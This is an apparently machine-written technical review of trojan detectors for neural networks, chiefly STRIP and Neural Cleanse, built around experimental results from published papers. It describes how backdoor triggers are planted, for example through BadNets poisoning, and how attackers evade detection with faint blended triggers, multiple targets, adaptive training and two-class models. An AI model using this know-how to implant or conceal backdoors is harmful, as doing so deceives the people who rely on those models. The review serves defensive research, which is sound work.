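# Trojan detectors compared: trigger size, model architecture, class-specific triggers and labelling needs

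## Trojaned models and the four questions put to a detector

A trojaned, or backdoored, neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. For these models, the trigger may be a sticker on an object, a picture blended faintly over the whole image, or a colour filter. The attacker usually wants images with the trigger to receive one particular label, called the target label.

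The problem arises because few people train large networks from scratch. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes three ways an attacker can exploit this: a data supplier can doctor the training data, a cloud service can tamper with the training, and a ready-made model may already contain a trojan when the user downloads it. In each case, the user gets a model made of millions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code.

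Several kinds of detector try to find trojans. STRIP perturbs each incoming image and monitors the model's predictions. Universal Litmus Patterns test a model with images learned for that purpose. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) trains a classifier to recognise trojaned models. The remaining methods are loosely called anomaly detection. The original experiments on these detectors date mostly from 2018 to 2021 and mostly used small image classifiers.

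### How the trojan gets in

The usual example of a trojaned model involves a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The training set held 8,612 images. Acting as the attacker, they copied stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and trained the network on the enlarged set. They did not change the architecture, because in their scenario the customer specifies it.

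Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels in the training set. The yellow square is the only reliable clue to the label in the doctored pictures, so the network learns to let the square override the rest of the sign. Gu and colleagues also tested a related attack that assigned random wrong labels to triggered signs, and found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

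The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This percentage, the attack success rate, was 94.2% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

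A customer who tests a network on images held back from training will not detect a trojan, because those images contain no trigger and so never set off the hidden behaviour. The test measures only how well the network does its advertised job. The network with the yellow-square trojan averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, and the network with the flower trojan reached 90.2%. In a parallel experiment on handwritten digits, 90 trojaned networks had error rates on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's.

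In the class-by-class traffic-sign results, the bomb-trigger network classified only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the honestly trained network. A customer with an honestly trained network for comparison might have noticed the gap, but would have little need to buy another network. The digit experiment also suggests that an attacker can often avoid such a visible drop in accuracy.

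An attacker can also plant a trojan by changing a trained model directly, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists separately as model poisoning. In one version, the attacker starts from a finished network, computes a trigger to suit it, reconstructs plausible inputs from the network itself, and retrains it on those inputs with the trigger added. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced MNTD, calls this a parameter attack. The 2022 survey by Wang and colleagues describes a more extreme attack that flips 84 bits out of a model's 88 million in computer memory and succeeds up to 92% of the time. Here the original training set is clean, so a defender could inspect every image in it and find nothing.

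### Which classes the trigger works on

Trojans differ in how they map true classes to wrong ones, and much of the later disagreement about detectors turns on this.

A source-agnostic trigger works on inputs of every class. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) stamped a small square in the corner of 600 out of 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and relabelled all 600 as 7. The trained model then classified a 3, an 8 or a 0 with the square as 7.

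A source-label-specific trigger works only on classes the attacker picked, called the source classes. If these are 1 and 2, the model classifies a 1 or a 2 with the square as a 7, but still classifies a 5 with the square as a 5. To confine the trojan to the source classes, the attacker can add cover samples to the training data, which are images of the other digits that carry the square but keep their true labels.

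In an all-to-all attack, the trigger sends each class to its own wrong class. With digits, for example, 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and so on, with 9 becoming 0. Gu and colleagues got a small network to output the intended wrong digit for more than 99% of triggered images.

Published papers use "single target" for different attacks. Gu and colleagues use it for their stop-sign attack, in which they poisoned and tested only stop signs. Xu and colleagues use it for an attack that makes the model classify any sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign. The sticker may well have worked on warning signs in Gu and colleagues' experiment too, since they used no cover samples, but they gave no figure for it.

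### What a detector examines and how to score it

Xu and colleagues distinguish three levels of detection. Input-level detection checks whether an input to a deployed model carries a trigger. Dataset-level detection looks for poisoned samples in the training set. Model-level detection assesses whether a whole network is trojaned, normally before deployment. An input-level detector has to run on every input for as long as the model is in use, while a model-level detector runs once. A dataset-level detector needs the training set, which the seller of a model may not provide, and it finds nothing if the attacker changed the weights directly.

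Detectors also differ in the access to the model they require. With black-box access, the defender can submit inputs and read the outputs, which in this literature are usually the probabilities the model assigns to each class. A service that returned only the most likely label would provide less information. With white-box access, the defender can also see the model's weights and activations, which are the values of the neurons inside the network.

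Gao and colleagues score an input-level detector by two error rates. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags as trojaned, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of trojaned inputs that it passes as clean. If the defender sets a stricter threshold for suspicion, the FAR falls and the FRR rises.

Model-level studies more often report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned case a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 100% is perfect ranking and 50% is chance. AUC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it also makes them look somewhat better than they are in use, where someone must choose a threshold. It also doesn't account for how rare trojans are. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are trojaned, and a detector catches all of them while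 wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. About 50 of the roughly 60 flagged models are then clean.

### The four questions

The size of the trigger matters because some detectors assume that it is small. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the smallest change that would push images into a given label, and they expect that change to be unusually small for a trojan's target. Published triggers run from a single bright pixel to a Hello Kitty cartoon spread over the whole picture. "Size" in fact bundles two quantities, as a formula from Xu and colleagues makes plain:

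x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

Here x is the clean image, x′ the triggered one and t the trigger pattern. The mask m is 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, and α is the trigger's transparency. A sticker has a small mask and α = 0, so it replaces a few pixels completely. A blended trigger has a mask of 1 everywhere, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments α was between 0.8 and 0.95, so the pattern contributed only 5% to 20% of each pixel. Detecting these large, faint triggers does not show that a detector would also work on large, bold ones.

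Applying a detector to a new architecture raises different problems for different methods. Gao and colleagues claim that STRIP is independent of architecture because it uses only a network's inputs and outputs. It will run on any classifier, but how well it separates clean from trojaned inputs may vary and has to be measured case by case. Transfer is harder for Universal Litmus Patterns and MNTD because they learn from example models. If those models all share one architecture, the detector may learn features specific to that architecture along with signs of a trojan.

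Class-specific triggers are harder for several detectors to catch because those detectors rely on a trigger working on inputs of every class. If a sticker makes a model classify everything as a speed-limit sign, a defender can look for an input whose label stays the same when the input is altered, or for a label that is suspiciously easy to reach. A sticker that works only on stop signs gives weaker evidence of both kinds. Gao and colleagues place class-specific attacks outside the threats STRIP is meant to handle, although they test it on one.

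The last question, what labelled material a method needs, requires some care with the word "label".

### Labels on data and labels on models

A data label records what an input shows, such as a stop sign, while a model label records whether a network is trojaned. Papers use "labelled data" or "training data" for both often enough to mislead readers, although the two kinds of label take quite different amounts of work to produce.

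Nobody has a large collection of trojaned models found in the wild, so defenders train their own examples, called shadow models. They make some clean and deliberately poison others, so they know each model's label without needing annotators. Training these models takes a lot of computing, though. NIST names the need to train thousands of shadow models as the main limitation of meta-classifiers, which use a model's features to classify it as clean or trojaned. The attacker's trojan also may not resemble any that the defender made.

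MNTD needs labelled images as well as labelled models, because the defender must train the shadow models on some correctly labelled images. Xu and colleagues allowed the defender 2% of the original training data in most of their experiments. Neural Cleanse needs no labelled models, but Wang and colleagues assume that its user has a set of correctly labelled samples. STRIP blends the incoming image with held-back images. It doesn't use the class labels of the held-back images, but the defender must know that they carry no trigger. Methods that scan the training set can work without a separate set of clean images, but they start from labels that the attacker may have falsified.

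### The senses of "anomaly detection"

Anomaly detection flags whatever differs markedly from the rest, without using examples of the attack. In this literature the anomaly may be a label, a training sample, an input or a model, and the tests for each have little else in common.

Neural Cleanse compares labels and flags a label if an abnormally small change to images of the other classes makes the model assign it. Activation clustering and spectral signatures compare the network's internal responses to training samples, and look for samples that stand apart from others with the same label. STRIP also fits the definition, although papers seldom classify it that way. The defender measures the range of the model's responses to blended clean images, and treats an incoming image as an outlier if its responses fall outside that range. A one-class variant of MNTD learns only from clean models and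 flags a network that looks unlike them. Universal Litmus Patterns and the main version of MNTD fall outside the definition because both learn from examples of clean and trojaned models.

| Detector | Level | Possible outlier | What the defender must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Input | A run-time input | Trigger-free images |
| Neural Cleanse | Model | A label | Correctly labelled clean images |
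| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Dataset | A training sample | The training set with its labels |
| MNTD, one-class variant | Model | A model | Clean labelled images, clean shadow models |
| MNTD, main version | Model | None: learns from both kinds | Clean labelled images, clean and trojaned shadow models |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | Model | None: learns from both kinds | Clean and trojaned example models |

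A detector's name also does not indicate what access it needs. Neural Cleanse uses the network's gradients, so it needs white-box access, while STRIP needs only the network's outputs. Xu and colleagues list spectral signatures as a black-box method, but this seems inconsistent with their own description of it as working on features from the network's later layers.

Whether anomaly detection fails against all-to-all attacks depends on what it compares. Neural Cleanse looks for an odd label, and there may be none because every label is a target in such an attack. If the attacker poisoned the training data, a method that compares samples can still look for the poisoned ones.

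## STRIP: testing each input by blending it with others

STRIP (STRong Intentional Perturbation) checks each image sent to a deployed model. Gao and colleagues designed it to exploit a weakness of source-agnostic triggers. Such a trigger overrides whatever else is in the image, so it should still do so after the defender blends in another image.

The STRIP paper demonstrates this with a trojaned digit model that classifies any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. Blending a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn produced widely varying predictions. With the square stamped on the same 8, the model predicted 7 for all four blends. A model without a trojan should not give the same answer each time, because its output should depend on what the picture shows.

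### From blended images to a score

For each incoming image, the defender goes through these steps:

1. Copy the image N times, and draw N images at random from a held-back set of clean ones.
2. Blend each copy with one of the drawn images by taking a weighted average of their pixels.
3. Run the N blends through the model, which returns a probability for every class each time.
4. Calculate the Shannon entropy of each set of probabilities, and average the N results.
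5. Flag the image as trojaned if the average is at or below a boundary chosen in advance.

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For the nth blend it is

Hₙ = − Σᵢ yᵢ · log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. The score for the incoming image is the mean over the blends:

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

A prediction that puts all its probability on one class has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that spreads it evenly over ten classes has log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A 60/40 split between two classes gives 0.97 bits, and a 97/3 split gives 0.19.

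The intuition behind STRIP is that a clean image gets different labels from one blend to the next, but the formula measures the uncertainty of each blend's prediction separately. If the model labelled one blend a 5 and the next a 3, both with full confidence, the score would be 0, the same as if a trigger were controlling the output.

STRIP therefore depends on the model being uncertain about blends of ordinary images, and that uncertainty varies with the data. Clean images had an average entropy of about 1 bit on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but only about 0.19 bits on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST model was fairly confident even on many blends of clean digits, which leaves little room below the clean scores for a boundary to separate out trojaned inputs.

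### Setting the boundary

The defender has no triggered images, so they must set the boundary using clean ones. Gao and colleagues first choose a false rejection rate (FRR), such as 1%. They then measure the entropies of some clean images, assume that these follow a normal distribution, and set the boundary at the 1st percentile of that distribution.

For MNIST with the square trigger, they scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered digits, using 100 blends for each. The clean entropies had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean, so

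boundary = 0.196 − 2.326 × 0.074 ≈ 0.024

The paper gives 0.026. Rounding in the published mean and standard deviation would explain the difference, and the paper's boundaries for FRRs of 2% and 3% are also slightly higher than the calculated ones.

| Dataset and trigger | Clean mean | Standard deviation | Boundary at 1% FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
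| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

The false acceptance rate (FAR) of 1.85% in the first row means that 37 of the 2,000 triggered digits went undetected. The paper's abstract gives an overall FAR of less than 1% at a 1% FRR, and a later comparison table gives 0.46%, which equals the average of 1.85% and three zeros. The text also states that a 1% FRR always kept the FAR below 1%, but the MNIST result contradicts this. Getting below 1% on MNIST required an FRR of 3%, which reduced the FAR to 0.75%.

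The results on CIFAR10 and GTSRB are much stronger. With the small trigger on CIFAR10, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029 bits, and the highest of any triggered image was below 0.00000001 bits. A boundary just below 0.029 bits would have classified all 4,000 of those images correctly.

The normal distribution is a rough fit at best, since entropy can't fall below zero. The MNIST mean is about 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and when the researchers tried an FRR of 0.05%, the calculated boundary was negative, so STRIP would have flagged nothing. Later users have avoided assuming a normal distribution. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) takes the percentile directly from the measured clean entropies. With 2,000 clean images and a 1% FRR, this would put the boundary at about the 20th lowest value. The STRIP code in the public benchmark BackdoorBench (*detection_infer.strip*) uses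 the smallest and largest clean entropies as its thresholds, so each threshold depends on a single image.

STRIP seems to raise few false alarms in practice. *SecurityNet* (2023), which tested detectors on publicly available models, reports a false positive rate of 0.0% for STRIP on models for CIFAR10 and SVHN, another image dataset. However, that experiment measured only false alarms, so a detector that never flagged anything would have done equally well.

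### Whether the sticker results hold up

Several groups have since tested STRIP on small opaque stickers like those used in BadNets, and most also got good results. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, found an AUC of 0.989 on CIFAR10. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, found 0.931 on the same dataset. Both groups used STRIP as a baseline for their own detectors, so they had no reason to exaggerate its performance.

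*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a common platform for testing attacks against defences, reports a large exception. With its false positive rate set at 5%, STRIP caught only 7% of BadNets inputs, barely more than the 5% it would have caught by flagging images at random. In the same experiment, it caught 91% and 99% of inputs from two attacks with more elaborate training. Pang and colleagues infer that the triggers in those two attacks dominated the blended image, which suggests that the BadNets trigger did not.

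The difference may come from how thoroughly each model learned its trigger. Guo and colleagues poisoned enough training images to reach an attack success rate of at least 98%, and the original STRIP experiments reached between 99.86% and 100%. The BadNets models on the TrojanZoo platform reached about 93% with no defence in place. A trigger that sometimes fails on an unaltered image will presumably fail more often when that image is blended with another. This is a guess, because the studies also differ in other ways. If it is right, STRIP is less reliable against trojans that work about 93% of the time, which are still dangerous.

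### Large triggers and faint ones

Gao and colleagues claim that STRIP is insensitive to trigger size. They tested this with a Hello Kitty cartoon that covered the whole of each CIFAR10 image. The cartoon was 70% transparent, so it supplied 30% of each pixel's value. The attack success rate was 99.98%. The lowest entropy among the clean images was 0.0035 and the highest among the triggered ones was 0.0024, so a threshold between these values separates the two groups perfectly. They therefore report 0% for both error rates.

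Those figures differ by 0.0011 bits on a scale that runs to 3.32. One more unusual image on either side could have closed the gap, so the claim of zero errors of both kinds is weakly supported. The claim that STRIP catches the triggered images is better supported. A defender would normally set the boundary from a chosen FRR, and in the CIFAR10 test with the small trigger, a 1% FRR gave a boundary of 0.28, more than 100 times the highest Hello Kitty entropy. If the clean entropies were similar here, STRIP would have caught every Hello Kitty image while flagging about 1% of the clean ones.

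Transparency may matter more than area. Blending dilutes the trigger: if the two pictures have equal weight, a pattern that supplied 30% of each pixel supplies only 15% afterwards. The researchers therefore tested their small CIFAR10 trigger at five levels of transparency, with the FRR set at 0.5%:

| Transparency | Attack success rate | Lowest clean entropy | Highest triggered entropy | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
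| 50% | 100% | 0.0235 | 0.000004 | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | 0.0314 | practically 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.0323 | 0.0167 | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.0040 | 0.0172 | 0% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0.0647 | 0.6218 | 0.10% |

From 80% transparency upwards, the two ranges overlap, and no boundary can separate them without errors. The FAR still stays at or near zero because the boundary is well above nearly all of the triggered images. The researchers comment that using a fainter trigger to evade STRIP also lowers the attack's success rate, but in their results the rate fell by only 0.07 percentage points.

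STRIP did much worse against blended triggers in later tests. Hou and colleagues tested it against an attack from the 2017 paper on blended triggers that Gao and colleagues had taken the Hello Kitty cartoon from. On CIFAR10 the AUC was 0.453, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.931 for the opaque sticker. *NCCR* (2025) also found a drop on CIFAR10, from a detection score of 0.9884 for BadNets to 0.7416 for blended triggers, and a similar drop on traffic signs. Hou and colleagues found a much smaller gap on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, where the AUC was 0.799 for the blended trigger and 0.840 for the sticker.

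A test on a different kind of model supports dilution as the cause. *When the World Lies* (2026) examines world models, which predict how a scene will develop so that a planner can choose a robot's next action. A STRIP-style check with eight blends separated patch triggers from clean inputs perfectly (AUC 1.00). The AUC was only 0.72 for a trigger added faintly to the image, because blending washed the trigger out before it could affect the chosen action.

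The number of pixels a trigger covers seems to matter less, and STRIP's formula doesn't include it. Pang and colleagues compared 3 × 3 with 6 × 6 patches and found STRIP less sensitive to size than another input filter, although somewhat less effective on the larger patches. The original claim is therefore roughly right for opaque stickers. Its support is weak for faint patterns over the whole image, because it rests on one successful test with one cartoon and STRIP has failed in later tests. Image filters used as triggers, and triggers that change from image to image, are even harder to detect.

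### Which models it can run on

STRIP uses only a model's outputs, so the same procedure runs on any image classifier. It sets its boundary using the model under test and needs no reference models. Guo and colleagues point out that STRIP, though described as "black-box", needs the full list of probabilities. If an online service returns only the most likely label, the defender can't compute the entropy of a prediction. Their own detector, SCALE-UP, needs only labels. It multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and checks how often the label stays the same.

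The networks in the original experiments were tiny. The digit model had 80,758 parameters, and the CIFAR10 and traffic-sign models had about 308,000 and 277,000. Gao and colleagues did compare two depths. On CIFAR10 with the large trigger, they tested a network with two convolutional layers against their usual one with eight:

| Preset FRR | FAR, 2-layer network | FAR, 8-layer network |
|---|---|---|
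| 2% | 0.45% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 0% |

They saw the same effect on MNIST, where an eight-layer network lowered the FAR at 1% FRR from 1.85% to 0%. They conclude that STRIP works better on deeper models, and suggest two reasons. A network with more parameters may memorise the trigger more firmly, which keeps the entropy of triggered images low. It may also learn the real classes more precisely, so that blending disturbs its predictions more and clean images have higher entropy.

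Two depths are weak evidence for a general rule. On CIFAR10, the shallow network also classified only about 70% of clean images correctly, compared with roughly 87% for the deeper one, so we can't tell whether depth or accuracy made the difference.

Some of STRIP's misses on the shallow network were also harmless. The researchers examined ten triggered images that STRIP had accepted as clean, and the network had given only four of them the attacker's label, "horse". The trigger had failed on the other six, three of which received their correct label. The FAR would have been lower if it had counted only successful attacks.

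Later tests used larger, standard networks. Guo and colleagues used ResNets, a common family of deep image classifiers, and STRIP's AUC for stickers fell from 0.989 on CIFAR10 to 0.959 on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and more varied pictures. In tests by Hou and colleagues, the AUC fell from 0.931 on CIFAR10 to 0.840 on the ImageNet subset. They used an 18-layer ResNet throughout, so the harder data must account for the fall. These results show that STRIP also works on networks far larger than the ones its designers used, but they don't support the idea that it improves steadily as models grow.

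STRIP needs a different score for models that don't classify whole images. A segmentation model, for example, labels every pixel, so *Poisoning the Pixels* replaced the single entropy with one for each pixel. STRIP was ineffective in that test, which used 250 clean and 250 poisoned images. World models have no classes, so *When the World Lies* measured how similar the chosen actions were across blends. For text, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words instead of blending inputs.

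### Clean images and running costs

The defender needs clean images to blend with incoming ones and to estimate the range of normal entropies. The images don't need labels, but they must resemble those the model was built for, and none can contain the trigger.

That last condition is hard to check because the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like. If some of the held-back images carried it, the model would tend to classify blends with them as the target label with high confidence. This would lower the entropy of clean inputs and make them harder to tell from inputs with the trigger. Images that the defender collected independently are safer than a sample from the supplier who may have poisoned the training set.

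The number of blends, N, largely determines how long each check takes. Gao and colleagues varied N from 2 to 100 on the traffic-sign model, a 20-layer ResNet, and found that about 10 blends were enough to separate all the clean images from all the triggered ones. A defender without triggered images can't repeat that test, so Gao and colleagues propose increasing N until the standard deviation of the clean images' entropies levels off. On the traffic-sign data, this method also gave 10.

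With N = 10, making the blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025, for a total of 6.125. Ordinary classification of one image took 4.63 milliseconds. The paper reports the total as 1.32 times the original inference time, but that ratio covers only the extra work. If the system classifies the image first and checks it afterwards, the whole process takes about 2.3 times as long as classification alone. Running the blends in parallel with the original image would reduce the delay but require more hardware or memory.

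Other measurements are less favourable. *BeniFul* (2024) used the settings in each method's original paper and counted 100 model runs per image for STRIP, 10 for SCALE-UP and 80 for TeCo, a detector that corrupts the image in various ways. Pang and colleagues timed STRIP at 0.18 seconds per image, which they call negligible. Neural Cleanse took 1,800 seconds to inspect a model, but it runs only once, and STRIP takes as long in total after 10,000 images. Even eight blends can be too many for a robot that has to react at once. *When the World Lies* judges its direct adaptation of STRIP impractical for real-time control and proposes comparing the model's internal representations of the blends instead. This is faster, but it requires access to the model's internals rather than only its outputs.

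### Models with ten triggers, and attackers who know the method

An attacker may put several triggers into one model, which hampers detectors that look for a single odd label. Gao and colleagues tested two versions of this attack on CIFAR10, each with ten triggers. In the first, each trigger led to a different class, so every class was a target. All ten triggers worked every time, and STRIP made no errors for most of them. Its worst result was a FAR of 0.1% at an FRR of 0.5%, for the "aeroplane" trigger. In the second, all ten triggers led to the same class, and STRIP separated clean from triggered images perfectly for each one.

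These results follow from STRIP's design. It examines one image at a time and checks only whether something in that image keeps the prediction fixed, so other triggers in the model don't affect the result. However, all twenty triggers were source-agnostic, and STRIP is less reliable when a trigger works only on inputs from chosen classes.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can train a model so that the entropies of clean and triggered images overlap. In Pang and colleagues' tests, one such attack cut STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points. Gao and colleagues also built an attack of this kind, and its success rate stayed at 99.95%. They reply that the attack also makes the entropies of clean images abnormal. In their test, these entropies no longer followed a normal distribution and were always above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, whereas those of ordinary CIFAR10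 models averaged about 1 bit. They saw the same pattern on traffic signs.

A defender can check for this without extra measurements, since setting the boundary already involves measuring the clean entropies. An abnormal distribution would be a reason to reject the whole model, even though STRIP could no longer pick out individual triggered images. The reply is convincing for the attack tested, but it doesn't rule out one that makes the clean and triggered entropies overlap while keeping the clean ones near their usual level.

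## Neural Cleanse: looking for an anomalous target label

While STRIP checks individual images, Neural Cleanse inspects the model. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a source-agnostic trojan creates a shortcut to its target label. An attacker would have to change a large part of each picture to make a clean network classify every kind of traffic sign as a speed-limit sign, but one small sticker is enough if the network is trojaned.

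### Recovering a trigger for each label

Trigger inversion is the search for the smallest change that sends images to a given label. It describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which controls how far the pattern replaces the image:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

An opaque sticker needs only mask values of 0 and 1. Neural Cleanse also allows values in between so that the defender can optimize the mask by gradient descent.

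For a candidate label y, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise the following quantity over a set of clean images:

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

f(x′) is the model's prediction for the altered image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives y a low probability. The second term, |m|, is the L1 norm of the mask, meaning the sum of its values. Minimising both terms favours a small trigger that makes the model predict y. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and Neural Cleanse adjusts it during the search so that the model still classifies more than 99% of the clean images as y once the trigger is added. The model's weights stay fixed. The defender repeats the search for every label, so a model with 43 classes yields 43 recovered triggers.

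The L1 norm depends on both a trigger's area and its transparency. A 4 × 4 opaque square has a norm of 16. A cartoon that covers a 32 × 32 image and supplies 30% of each pixel, like the Hello Kitty trigger in the STRIP tests, has a norm of about 307, the same as an opaque square about 17.5 pixels wide.

A perfect search would return a trigger no larger than the attacker's, and possibly smaller, because a smaller pattern may set off the same trojan. Wang and colleagues compared the size of the attacker's trigger with the size of the one the search found in six trojaned models. In four of them, the attacker's trigger was a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two were made with the parameter attack, which computes a trigger to suit an already trained network, and their triggers covered 7%.

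| Model | Norm of attacker's trigger | Norm of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 12.00 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 |
| PubFig (faces) | 576 | 171.11 |
| Parameter attack, square | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Parameter attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 |

In the first four models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original and roughly resembled it. In the last two, it appeared somewhere else and looked different. All six recovered triggers still worked on more than 97.5% of images. A large trigger is therefore not always hard to detect, since the network may have learned a much smaller version of it.

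### The anomaly index

Neural Cleanse next tests whether any label's norm is unusually small. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD): take the median of all the norms, measure how far each norm lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label is then

index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

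Suppose a model with ten classes gives the norms 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 30. The median is 99.5. The distances from it, in order of size, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 69.5, so the MAD is 2.5. For the last label,

index = 69.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5) ≈ 18.8

which is far above the threshold. Now suppose the attacker used a larger trigger, and the last norm is 96 instead of 30. The median and the MAD stay the same. The smallest norm is now 95, which belongs to a clean label, and its index is 4.5 / 3.71, or about 1.2. The target label scores only 0.9, and the model passes.

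The result also depends on how much the clean labels' norms vary. If the MAD were 25 instead of 2.5, a label with a norm of 30 would score about 1.9 and go undetected.

Wang and colleagues justify the threshold of 2 by saying that a label above it has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. That figure assumes that the norms follow a normal distribution, which they don't seem to. If they did, about 29 of the 1,283 labels in the YouTube Face model should fall below the cut-off by chance, but the clean version had none and the trojaned version had 23 in addition to the real target. The threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb that worked on these models, since all six trojaned ones had an index above 3 and all their clean counterparts were below 2.

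### How large a trigger, and how many targets

To find the method's limits, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square and, in separate tests, gave one model several triggers with different target labels.

| Dataset | Labels | Largest trigger detected | Most target labels detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 18% of the image | 3 (30%) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 14 × 14 pixels (19%) | 8 (18.6%) |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% of the image | 375 (29.2%) |
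| PubFig | 65 | Not reported | 24 (36.9%) |

On GTSRB, the norm of the target label grew with the size of the square trigger until it was no smaller than those of clean labels. The researchers expect the limit on detectable trigger size to be higher for models with more labels, because pushing every image into any one clean label then takes a larger change. The YouTube Face result fits this explanation. However, GTSRB has four times as many labels as MNIST and almost the same limit, so the number of labels can't be the only factor.

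The shape and colour of the trigger mattered less. Neural Cleanse detected squares filled with random colours on all four datasets, and triangles and checkerboards on GTSRB.

The index also fails, for a different reason, when too many labels are targets. Suppose five of ten labels are targets with norms from 28 to 32, and the other five have norms from 98 to 102. The median is 65 and the MAD is 35, so even the smallest norm has an index of only about 0.7. In principle, the index could work as long as fewer than half the labels are targets, but in the experiments it failed earlier. On GTSRB, it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels were targets.

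Trigger inversion still worked in these cases. The target labels all had smaller norms than the clean labels, and the recovered triggers looked like the originals. A defender who inspected these triggers by eye could have become suspicious even though the index flagged nothing.

Several triggers for the same label are less of a problem. When nine squares in different positions all led to one label, a single run recovered only one of them. But the defender can retrain the model on correctly labelled images that carry the recovered trigger, then run the search again. Three rounds reduced the success rate of all nine triggers to below 5%.

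All these results concern source-agnostic triggers. To find a trigger that works only on chosen classes, Wang and colleagues propose searching separately for each pair of source and target labels.

### Why it can't judge a model with two classes

With only two labels, the anomaly index is the same for every model, as Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, prove. Call the two norms a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is halfway between them, at (a + b)/2, so each norm lies (b − a)/2 from it. The MAD is the median of two equal distances, which is also (b − a)/2. Therefore

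index = [(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

In a two-class model, the norms cancel out of the anomaly index, so the index is the same whether they are 95 and 100 or 5 and 500. It is always below the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse never flags a two-class model, such as one that sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased.

With a third class, the smallest norm can score above 2, but only if it lies about three times as far below the middle norm as the largest lies above it. The problem comes from the index, not from trigger inversion, so a defender with only two classes could still compare the two recovered triggers directly, but would need another rule for deciding what counts as suspicious.

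### Deeper networks

Qiu and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse on four deep networks, using a white square on CIFAR10 and a white triangle on GTSRB. Both triggers worked on more than 99% of images. Each covered 3.5% of the image, well within the range Neural Cleanse had handled before. The researchers trained one clean and one trojaned model for each network and dataset.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
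|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 million | Both correct | Flagged both |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 million | Passed both | Flagged both |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 million | Passed both | Passed both |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 million | Passed both | Passed both |

Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean model from the trojaned one only for VGG19 on CIFAR10. Overall, it detected three of the eight trojaned models and wrongly flagged two of the eight clean ones.

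Qiu and colleagues found that in deeper networks the recovered trigger looked more like the objects in the target class and less like the real trigger. They suggest that the more abstract features of these networks make inversion harder. The search looks for any small pattern that changes the label, so it can also find adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to mislead a model and which exist in clean models too. If it finds such a pattern for every label, the target label no longer stands out.

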